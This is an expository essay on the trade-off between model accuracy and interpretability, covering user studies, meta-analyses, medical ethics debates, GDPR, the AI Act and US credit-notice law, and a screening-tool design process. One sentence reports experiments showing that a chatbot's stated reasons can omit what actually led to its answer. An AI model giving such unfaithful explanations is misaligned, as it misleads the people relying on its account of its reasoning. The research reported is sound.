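Bansal and colleagues also tried to counter over-reliance by highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less with its low-confidence advice, but they did not become significantly more accurate. One possible reason is that the model was right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the low-confidence half, so readers who became more sceptical of all those answers, without knowing which were wrong, would reject more good answers than bad ones.

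The test with law questions is the closest of these to using a modern chatbot, which gives an answer with a fluent argument for it. The researcher had written a supporting argument for every option, so even the wrong answers came with a plausible case. A chatbot can also argue plausibly for a wrong answer, and the experiments with hidden hints showed that its stated reasons may leave out what actually led to the answer. The comparison is loose, because people can question a chatbot and because RoBERTa got only 65% of the questions right.

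### Are interpretable models easier to understand?

Two other studies measured both explainability and accuracy to test whether users find supposedly interpretable models easier to understand.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) used two public-policy tasks. One was predicting which Portuguese students will fail, so that schools can offer them tutoring. The other was predicting which houses near Seattle are worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors know which to visit. The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first task and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Each participant saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values), along with how important each feature was to the model overall. They then predicted the model's output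 for one student or house and named the feature that mattered most.

Neither interpretable nor black-box models were significantly easier to understand on either question. Participants were best at predicting the verdicts of a black box, shown without SHAP values when the verdicts were about students and with them when the verdicts were about houses. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. When asked for the most important feature of a decision tree, many chose the one at the top or bottom of the diagram, contrary to the instructions. About a third of the ratings indicated confusion, and confused participants were much worse at predicting verdicts, except for the black box without SHAP values, which gave them the least to read. This fits the overload account, but people who struggle with a task may also report more confusion about everything in it.

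The study shows that people do not necessarily understand a model when they see it as a tree diagram or a formula. It is weaker evidence that people can understand black boxes, because each person answered one question of each kind per model, and a teacher who knows nothing about a model can often guess that it will predict failure for a student with many absences. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the question about the most important feature confused people, because it showed one student but asked about the model as a whole.

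They also argue that black boxes can be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. In the housing task, the best black box was right on 85% of the quarter of houses it ranked highest, and the best interpretable model on 78%. But that black box was XGBoost, which no participant saw. The random forest used in the survey also scored 78%. In both tasks, the overall accuracy of the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by no more than one percentage point.

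*Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) tested diagrams like the one from DARPA that Rudin criticises. These diagrams rank linear regression as the most explainable, followed by decision trees, support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary), ensembles of models and neural networks. Medical students rated from 1 to 7 how well each kind of model explained a diagnosis. One group of 100 saw models that detect heart disease from 13 measurements, and another of 101 saw models that detect tumours in brain scans. The table gives each model's accuracy and median rating.

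| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63.4% | 4 | 44.5% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 73.9% | 6 | 58.0% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82.3% | 3.5 | 65.7% | 3 |
| Random forest | 77.5% | 5 | 66.0% | 4 |
| Neural network | 84.4% | 2 | 89.5% | 2 |

The ratings form three groups instead of a smooth curve. Students rated the two tree-based models highest, linear regression and the support vector machine level in the middle, and the unexplained neural network lowest. Across four datasets, an earlier study by the same team (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021) also found a much less gradual trade-off than theory assumes.

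The random forest's high rating is partly an artefact. The students rated a picture that did not show all of its 100 trees, and such a picture can look clear because it omits most of what the model does. The accuracy figures for the scans are also a poor guide to what simple models can achieve. About 55% of the scans showed no tumour, so always answering "no tumour" would have been more accurate than the linear regression.

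In a second survey, 98 medical students rated explanations of the neural network that diagnoses from brain scans. Marking the area that led to the diagnosis and showing similar scans both had a median rating of 6. A picture of the areas the network relies on in general had a median of 3, and no explanation had a median of 2. Students thus preferred explanations that were about the individual case and easy to absorb. Herm and colleagues did not test whether any of these explanations improved diagnoses, and the experiment on beer reviews is a reason not to assume that they would.

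### Results across many studies

Single experiments depend heavily on the task, so several teams have pooled them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average performance of the team − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation,

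so that results from different tasks share a scale. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

This comparison is between studies that also differed in many other ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a more direct one, pooling 27 articles on classification tasks. The 7,706 participants received a model's advice either with or without explanations, and the explanations added only a small average gain in performance. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation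 (feature contributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) did not significantly change the result.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, give a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed. They recorded what participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Without feedback, human–AI teams that received explanations did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.31). With feedback, they did somewhat better than that benchmark (g = 0.3), although the interval around the estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. For teams without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

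The idea is plausible because an officer who learns afterwards which loans failed can work out which kinds of explanation accompany the model's mistakes. But only 24 results had both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 that had explanations alone, and no study varied feedback experimentally. A positive g also doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every review and outperformed both the model and unassisted people, whether or not they saw explanations.

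These results give a bank little reason to accept a less accurate model only because its explanations might help officers make better decisions. A bank that hopes for this benefit should test its officers with and without the explanations, both on cases the model gets right and on cases it gets wrong.

### When explanations help

People who can judge a case independently can check the model's explanation. On the book reviews, unlike the other two tasks, explaining the model's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have recognised the model's errors and learned to discount its reasons.

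In the pooled experiments, too, combining people with AI beat either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A person who can barely do the task has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. This is a problem for using explanations as a safeguard, because organisations have most reason to use a model where it outperforms their staff.

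An explanation can narrow the difference in skill if it makes the answer easy to verify. Suppose a language model reports that a tenant may end a 40-page lease early. If it quotes the relevant clause and gives the page number, the reader can check the claim in a minute. An argument about how leases usually work would not help her check it. The quotation protects her better against an invented right than against an overlooked exception, because a later clause could override the one quoted. The LIME explanation that highlighted the word "Posting" was also useful because it was easy to verify, in that case with a simple count.

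A loan officer looking at an application's SHAP values can see that debt added eight points to the risk, but she has no separate way to know how many it should have added.

Knowing a model's weaknesses may be more useful than knowing the reasons for its individual outputs. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. The warning about unusual rooms in the apartment experiment worked similarly, alerting people when to look harder without explaining the model.

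### What the experiments cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. The apartment experiments used lay people, and the teachers in the study by Bell and colleagues had no connection to the students whose records they saw. A loan officer uses the same model for years, sees some of the outcomes and answers for her mistakes. Experience might teach her where the model fails or lead her to stop reading the explanations, and a study in which people judge thirty cases in one sitting can't show which.

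The experiments are also weak evidence about how people now use language models. Vaccaro and colleagues ended their search in June 2023, only months after chatbots became popular, and in over 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In the minority of tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the average result was positive (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero), compared with −0.27 for decisions. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot and edits it line by line may benefit from explanations in ways that experiments on choosing between two labels do not measure.

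User studies also measure only the decisions of the person using the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading apartments because they had read the coefficients and seen that the model overvalued bathrooms. A developer with the same access could have fixed the model before anyone used it. A regulator can check that a readable model does not use race, and a defendant can find a wrong entry in her record. An average of how accurately participants priced apartments would not include any of these benefits. In the pneumonia case, one person who noticed the asthma term could have protected every later patient, but she would have counted as only one participant in a user study.

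## When an opaque model is acceptable and when reasons are required

If explanations rarely improve decisions, an organisation may question whether to give up any accuracy to provide them. Philosophers have debated this mostly with medicine in mind, where a wrong prediction can kill and doctors have long used treatments nobody could explain.

### Reliability without an explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler medical models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is good evidence that patients benefit from it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reject that conclusion but set out the reasoning behind it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain.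 If medicine accepts opaque drugs because they work, it seems inconsistent to refuse opaque models that work. And if an interpretable model misses more disease, choosing it for its explanations harms patients' health.

London also points out that a convincing explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer because they believed this made the disease less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was wrong. When causes are this poorly understood, London trusts careful tests of results more than explanations of the mechanism. On this view, a hospital should approve a model as it would a drug, for one stated task and after a trial comparing it with existing care. The hospital should also keep checking the model after approval.

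London therefore interprets the case of the pneumonia model that scored patients with asthma as low-risk differently. The model was right about who dies under standard treatment, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs treatment, a task nobody had tested. Restricting models to tested tasks would have prevented the harm. But someone first has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case people noticed because they could read the pattern the model had learned.

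Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general account of when a doctor may believe an opaque model. Under their "computational reliabilism", a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a black box calculates doses of chemotherapy. Four kinds of evidence could show that it is reliable:

- developers have compared its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
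- its results do not depend on arbitrary modelling choices;
- similar systems have a record of success;
- experts in the field have examined and endorsed it.

They also argue that explaining a black box doesn't solve the problem, because a program that draws a heatmap over a scan is another algorithm that the doctor cannot survey, so she has to trust two systems. This is a good argument against heatmaps and surrogate models, but a weaker one against points tables and counterfactuals, which people can check without trusting a second program.

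Durán and Jongsma do not conclude that doctors should simply follow a reliable model. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and both can accept the prediction. Choosing between immediate treatment and waiting requires judging which risk is worse for this baby, and evidence of the model's reliability cannot settle that.

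### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that good test results are much less likely to carry over to another hospital for a model than for a drug, which usually works there too if the trial included similar patients. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Several networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A model can fail like this even in another hospital in the same city.

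A model can also become unreliable as conditions change, whereas aspirin works the same way from one year to the next. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that uses postcodes to judge how serious a cancer is. One postcode contains a toxic factory, so the model rightly treats doubtful scans from there as severe. If 70 of every 100 such patients have a severe cancer, the other 30 are false alarms. Suppose that five years after the factory closes, only 20 do. The model still classes all 100 as severe, so false alarms rise to 80. Nobody may notice, because a patient who has an unnecessary operation and stays healthy looks like a success.

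These examples count against relying on a single trial, but they don't show that opacity caused the failures. An interpretable model would also go wrong if it used the postcode. In the heart-attack survey, the explainable boosting machine lost about as much accuracy from one year to the next as the black boxes did. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. But transparency gives a hospital another way to find the fault. Someone who sees a large term for one postcode can ask what is special about it before any patient has an unnecessary operation.

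Grote's other main objection is that doctors who cannot see what a model relies on do not know when to overrule it. Many experiments have found that faulty algorithmic advice leads clinicians to make mistakes, and junior doctors are especially likely to defer to it. A trial also measures only a model's average performance, which may be a poor guide to how it will do on an unusual patient. The problem is real, but making the model readable may not solve it, since people who could see a model's coefficients were worse at correcting its errors.

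*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a more favorable view of imperfect explanations. It argues that they can help clinicians understand roughly how a system behaves, make doctor and model more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The pooled experiments found little gain in accuracy, but they did not measure whether explanations help with justification.

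Hatherley and colleagues make a more practical point. Patients benefit from an accurate diagnosis only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they do not understand. Suppose doctors working alone are right about 80% of cases. A black box is right about 90%, but only 60% of doctors use it. An interpretable model is right about 87%, and 90% of doctors use it. If users simply follow the model, the overall rates are

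black box: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86.0%

interpretable model: 0.9 × 87% + 0.1 × 80% = 86.3%.

The less accurate model does slightly better. Hatherley and colleagues think this can justify designing for doctors' preferences even if those preferences are mere prejudice. But the result depends entirely on the rates of use, which a hospital would have to measure, and training might persuade more doctors to use the black box. Patients may also disagree with doctors. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizen juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

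#### Values that patients cannot see

A model that recommends treatments has to rank them by some criterion. If it uses expected years of life, it will badly serve a patient who would accept a shorter life with less pain. Véliz and colleagues argue that when the model is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find out whether a recommendation reflects such assumptions about what patients value, so the patient cannot give properly informed consent.

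Durán and Jongsma reply that the fault lies in offering a single recommendation, not in opacity. The system could list several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, for the doctor to discuss with the patient. That would solve much of the problem. The developer could also state in one sentence what the model was trained to maximise, without access to the network's internal workings. Values can still enter less visibly. For instance, the model can learn past doctors' views of what counts as a normal body from their diagnoses. Someone has to examine the training labels to find such an assumption, and a fully readable model trained on the same labels would contain it too.

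### Is the choice a value judgement?

Some philosophers hold that nobody can choose between accuracy and interpretability on technical grounds alone. They start from what they call inductive risk: how much evidence a person should demand before acting depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as performing an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor should then order a biopsy whenever

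20 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

where p is the probability of cancer. This gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The data can supply p, but no data can supply the 20.

*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) extends this reasoning from thresholds to the design of a whole system. Developers decide what to predict, which data to use, which definition of fairness to adopt and how to present the outputs, and these decisions involve trade-offs that reflect values. A score used in criminal sentencing is therefore as value-laden as a judge's opinion. One of the trade-offs Biddle lists is between accuracy and interpretability.

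Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, reply that developers can often settle this particular trade-off without appealing to moral values, once they have specified what the model is for. They define a real trade-off by two conditions:

- **T1:** there are two desirable things, and the developer cannot have both in full.
- **T2:** choosing between them is hard, because each option is better in some relevant respect and neither is as good as the other in all of them.

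If either condition fails, there is no trade-off between performance and explanation. T1 fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box, as Rudin expects for tables with meaningful columns. The heart-attack survey is close to such a case, so choosing the explainable boosting machine there did not require a theory of patients' rights.

Grote and Buchholz use AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as an example of a failure of T2. Biologists would like to understand why proteins fold as they do, but they are a long way from that. In the meantime, they treat each predicted structure as a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory. Accuracy makes these hypotheses useful, so the choice of an opaque network is easy. That choice may also be temporary, because researchers could later distil a simpler model from the network, although nobody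 has yet done this with AlphaFold.

They also discuss breast scans, for which Barnett and colleagues built a prototype network whose comparisons resemble a radiologist's reasoning. Its accuracy is close to that of the best black boxes, but the remaining gap weakens the argument. If the prototype network misses even a few more tumours in every ten thousand scans, a hospital still has to make a value judgement about whether readable reasoning is worth those missed tumours.

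Specifying a model's purpose can also hide a judgement. Biologists can treat AlphaFold purely as a prediction tool because a wrong structure wastes some of their laboratory time. If a bank declared that its credit model existed purely to predict default, accuracy would be the only criterion, and the bank would have decided in advance that applicants' interest in reasons does not count. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that values matter even when researchers only want to explain a phenomenon, because a greater risk from being wrong calls for more transparency.

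*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024), however, challenges the common assumption that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability corresponds directly to a conflict between the social goals behind them. Hatherley and colleagues' argument about doctors who ignore black boxes gives one reason to doubt this assumption. The goal is to benefit patients, and the model with the higher test score may not do that if doctors ignore it.

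Grote and Buchholz are therefore right that evidence is enough when the accuracy gap is close to zero or when nobody has a use for the reasons. In other cases, evidence can narrow the choice, but someone has to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

### Criteria for accepting an opaque model

A rough formula shows which facts bear on those remaining cases:

expected harm = (error rate) × (share of errors that nobody catches in time) × (harm from each uncaught error).

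An opaque model's advantage is usually a lower error rate, while an interpretable model's may be that people catch a larger share of its errors. Suppose a black box is wrong in 6% of cases and an interpretable model in 7%, and nobody catches any of the black box's errors. The interpretable model does less harm if people catch more than one in seven of its errors without changing its correct answers to wrong ones. If it were wrong in 12% of cases, they would have to catch more than half. The larger the accuracy gap, the larger the share of errors that explanations must help people catch, and the experiments on human decisions suggest that explanations will often help little.

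The share of uncaught errors depends mostly on three things besides explanations. The most important is whether someone can check the output without knowing how the model produced it. The stability of the setting matters because past reliability is good evidence only while conditions stay the same. The speed of feedback determines how long a fault can last. If a bank decides 1,000 applications a month, a fault adds two wrong approvals per hundred applications, and defaults take 18 months to appear, the bank will make about 360 bad loans before it sees the first evidence of the fault.

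An error does more harm when it is larger or cannot be undone. A mistaken amputation is far worse than a mistaken charge that can be refunded.

A person may be owed reasons even when the decision is correct, and this criterion does not fit the formula. A court that rightly sends a defendant to prison would still wrong her by withholding its reasons. Greater accuracy cannot make up for missing reasons, although a fairly small set of accurate facts may be enough to provide them.

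| | Machine-checked proof | Protein structure | Tumour on a scan | Refusal of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an uncaught error | Small | Mostly wasted work | Severe, often permanent | Moderate to severe |
| Can anyone check the output itself? | Yes, completely | Yes, in the laboratory | Positives yes, negatives hardly | Approvals yes, refusals hardly |
| Stability of the setting | Complete | High | Changes with equipment and patients | Changes with the economy |
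| Speed of feedback | Immediate | Weeks or longer | Days for positives, years for negatives | A year or more, if ever |
| Is someone owed reasons? | No | No | The patient, about her options | The applicant |
| Likely accuracy gap | No readable alternative | Very large | Substantial | Often small |

A single criterion can outweigh all the others. If a model's output can be checked completely, its opacity hardly matters, whatever the other answers are, because an error that everyone can detect need not do any harm. A duty to give reasons can rule out a model that does well on every other criterion.

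#### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the clearest case where an opaque model is acceptable. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Nobody can trace how the network arrived at them, but about 45% came with code that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

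Lean is a programming language for proofs. The author writes the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and a small, fixed program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether the code came from a professor, a neural network or a random process. Mathematicians have to read only the definitions and the theorem's statement, to make sure the theorem answers the question they asked.

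The remaining papers take more work to check because a mathematician has to read them or translate them into code. But a written proof shows every step, so readers can find its errors without knowing anything about the model. OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error a day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

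A proof is unusual because the output itself contains all the reasons to accept it. A medical diagnosis is only a claim, so its support has to come from elsewhere. Computer code lies in between. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers on the cases tested, but not that it has no hidden flaws.

#### Black holes and independent checks

Many scientific outputs have no complete check of this kind, but researchers can compare several methods. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines an especially difficult example. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, which sample only scattered points of the signal. Very different images fit the same data, so an algorithm has to use assumptions to fill in the rest, and nobody can observe a black hole up close to check the image.

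Astronomers have a strong reason to use fast, opaque methods because they collect data faster than they can analyse it. For example, the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 used observations from 2017, and an image from the 2018 observations appeared only in 2024.

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method. Its training data must cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities. Researchers must keep track of any bias their design choices introduce. They should test the method where other methods have already given good answers. When they apply it to new cases, its results should agree with those of independent methods. If these conditions hold, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method interpretable.

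Agreement between two methods is much stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1/82). If shared training data makes them fail together in 5% of cases, both are right in 85%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 5.6% of the time (5/90).

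This is a practical worry in astronomy. A method called PRIMO produced a sharper image of the M87 black hole after learning from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. The simulations assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations, so PRIMO's image is not fully independent of the first image. In cosmology, a network learned to estimate to within about 10% the density of matter in the universe from a single simulated galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and because it was opaque, researchers could not easily tell what it had learned.

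Doboszewski and Elder's conditions would suit many uses outside science. A hospital could compare an opaque model that reads scans with radiologists on past cases, and keep sending a sample of new scans to both. But a doctor with a patient in intensive care may have to act on the information she has, while astronomers can wait for agreement before they publish.

#### Outputs that people can check on one side only

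Cancer detection only partly meets the criterion of checkability. When a model flags a suspicious mole, a doctor can remove tissue and have it examined, so a false alarm leads to a minor operation and a clear answer. When the model finds nothing, the patient goes home, and a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. An opaque model is therefore easier to accept for adding patients to the biopsy list than for removing them from it. A hospital can partly make up for the missing check by having a specialist review a random sample of the negative results.

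Lending has the same asymmetry. The bank eventually learns which approved borrowers default, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a model wrongly refuses everyone with an unusual employment history, the bank's loan data will not show the error, and retraining on that data may preserve it. The refused applicant is often the only person who can notice the mistake, and only if she knows what counted against her.

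Credit refusals are the clearest everyday case for requiring reasons. A refusal may decide whether someone can buy a home, and the bank learns only slowly whether the borrowers it accepted repay, and never whether those it refused would have. The accuracy gap between opaque and interpretable models is often small. Even when it isn't, the bank can keep its opaque model and still owe the applicant an accurate account of what drove the refusal. Whether a post-hoc explanation is good enough is partly a legal matter.

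### What the law requires

#### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Lawyers long disputed whether they could also demand an explanation. The GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble, which is not binding, but Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

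The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this dispute on February 27, 2025, in a case about the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

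Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. A bank therefore could not comply by handing over a network's parameters, and even publishing a readable model may not be enough if the person affected cannot see how it applied to her. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a bank that uses a black box with a sound post-hoc method can comply.

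The words "actually applied" still mean that an explanation must match what the model did. In the earlier example, conditional SHAP assigned four points of risk to a debt that the model ignored. A bank that passed on that explanation would be describing a principle it had not applied.

The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a bank whose officers genuinely decide each case may fall outside it. However, the court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. French law goes further for public bodies. Even when an official makes the final decision, a public body must tell citizens who ask how far an algorithm contributed and which data it used. It must also disclose the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weights. A public body could hardly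 extract a meaningful list of weights from a large neural network.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanations.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. The model itself doesn't have to be interpretable, since good documentation and a post-hoc explanation tool could be enough if users can interpret the results.

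Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Explanations alone are unlikely to achieve this, given the experiments on over-reliance.

If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms a person's interests, Article 86 lets her ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a human made the final choice. It concerns the decision as a whole, so explaining the model's output may be only part of the answer. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. It covers a list of sensitive uses, such as credit, employment and education, but not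 AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient whose scan an AI medical device misread would therefore usually have to rely on another law to get an explanation.

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which still has the original date. But it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules were also postponed, so an applicant who relies on it before December 2027 may not succeed.

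#### American credit notices

In the United States, the duty to explain credit refusals is much older than machine learning and applies whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and the official commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

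Even with a fully readable model, a lender still has to choose which reasons to list. The commentary accepts several methods of choosing them for scoring systems. A lender may list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The table below applies both methods to the applicant who scored 50 on the bank's points table, using invented averages. She scored at least the average on the remaining lines.

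| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 10 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| Debt repayments | 10 | 16 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Card limit in use | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Savings | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Her debt repayments are the second most important reason by one method and the fourth by the other, so a bank that lists only two reasons would mention them if it used the first method but not the second. She wouldn't learn from either list that improving any one of the four to the top level would have got her approved. An American notice can therefore be accurate but less useful to her than the counterfactual that the EU court had in mind.

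A lender with a black-box model can use SHAP or a similar method to choose the reasons, since the averages in the table play the same part as SHAP's baseline. But the lender runs a legal risk if the method credits a factor that the model did not use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, said in 2022 guidance that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by pointing to its model's complexity, and that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to validate them. Lenders have little reason to treat such guidance as permanent, since the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025. However, the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which the withdrawal left in place.

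#### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would give away a valuable model. In the Austrian case, the EU court ruled that this objection does not justify automatic refusal. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. National law cannot exclude her right in advance for every case that involves a trade secret. The AI Act lets authorities inspect a system but requires them to keep its trade secrets confidential.

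American credit law mostly avoids the conflict by requiring less disclosure. A notice must name the main factors, but the lender need not disclose their weights or explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so competitors learn little from a list of four factors.

Criminal courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. Biddle examines *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the company would not reveal how it weighed the inputs. The defendant faced years in prison but had less right to learn how his score was calculated than an Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract. The court did require written warnings about the score's limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence.

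## A design process for applications prone to opacity

The law sets a minimum for what an organisation must explain, but the organisation still has to choose and build a model that can meet it. If a team trains the strongest black-box model it can and only then looks for explanations, it never learns how much accuracy an interpretable model would have lost. In the process below, the team measures that loss before committing to an architecture.

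| Step | Product |
|---|---|
| Name the decision and everyone entitled to an account of it | A one-page statement |
| Write requirements for the explanations | A list of tests that a system can fail |
| Build a strong interpretable baseline | The best readable model the team can make |
| Measure the accuracy gap | An estimate with an interval, by group and by site |
| Convert the gap into outcomes | A count of people helped and harmed |
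| Choose an architecture | A provisional decision, with an agreed margin |
| Test the explanations with their users | A comparison of decisions with and without them |
| Prepare for operation | Plans for validation, logging, monitoring, appeals and a fallback |
| Fix the conditions that reopen the choice | A list of triggers |

### The decision and the requirements

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to find a liver disease early enough to slow it. A screening tool will use age, prescriptions and routine blood results from the records of 10,000 people, 500 of whom are ill, to select people to invite for a scan. The statement should say that the tool allocates scans and that a doctor makes the diagnosis afterwards. It should also list the people entitled to an explanation, including the nurses who review borderline results, the doctors, the developers, the safety board and the people whom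 the tool does not invite. This last group is the easiest to forget, although a missed illness harms them most.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote guidance on such choices with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* gives priority in most cases to the rationale for an output and to who is responsible for it. *What goes into an explanation?*, also from the ICO, separates outcome-based explanations of a single decision from process-based explanations of how an organisation designs and runs the system. A woman who gets no invitation has no letter giving reasons, but she can still use a process-based explanation, such as a public notice of whom the tool covers, how many ill people it misses and how to ask for a scan anyway.

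The requirements should be specific enough for a system to fail them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the American standards agency NIST, proposes four principles that a team can turn into tests. The thresholds below are invented.

| Principle | Requirement for the screening tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: the system supplies reasons or evidence | Every invitation names up to three facts that raised the person's score | Inspect 200 letters |
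| Meaningful: the intended reader understands them | At least 80% of recipients can name a fact they could check or correct | Interview 100 recipients |
| Explanation accuracy: the reasons match the actual process | Replacing a named fact with a typical value lowers the score in at least 99% of cases | Rerun the model on 1,000 records |
| Knowledge limits: the system operates only where it is suitable and confident enough | The tool gives no score for children or for records without blood results | Submit 500 unsuitable records |

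Phillips and colleagues warn that the second and third principles can conflict, because a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to a lay reader. They also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a letter may correctly name the blood result behind a decision that is wrong because the laboratory made an error.

How much explanation is enough depends partly on existing practice. In citizen juries co-commissioned by the ICO, most jurors thought that where a human would normally explain a decision, an explanation of an AI decision should be similar. A nurse who orders a scan today would probably mention the blood result that worried her, so a letter that names three facts meets that standard.

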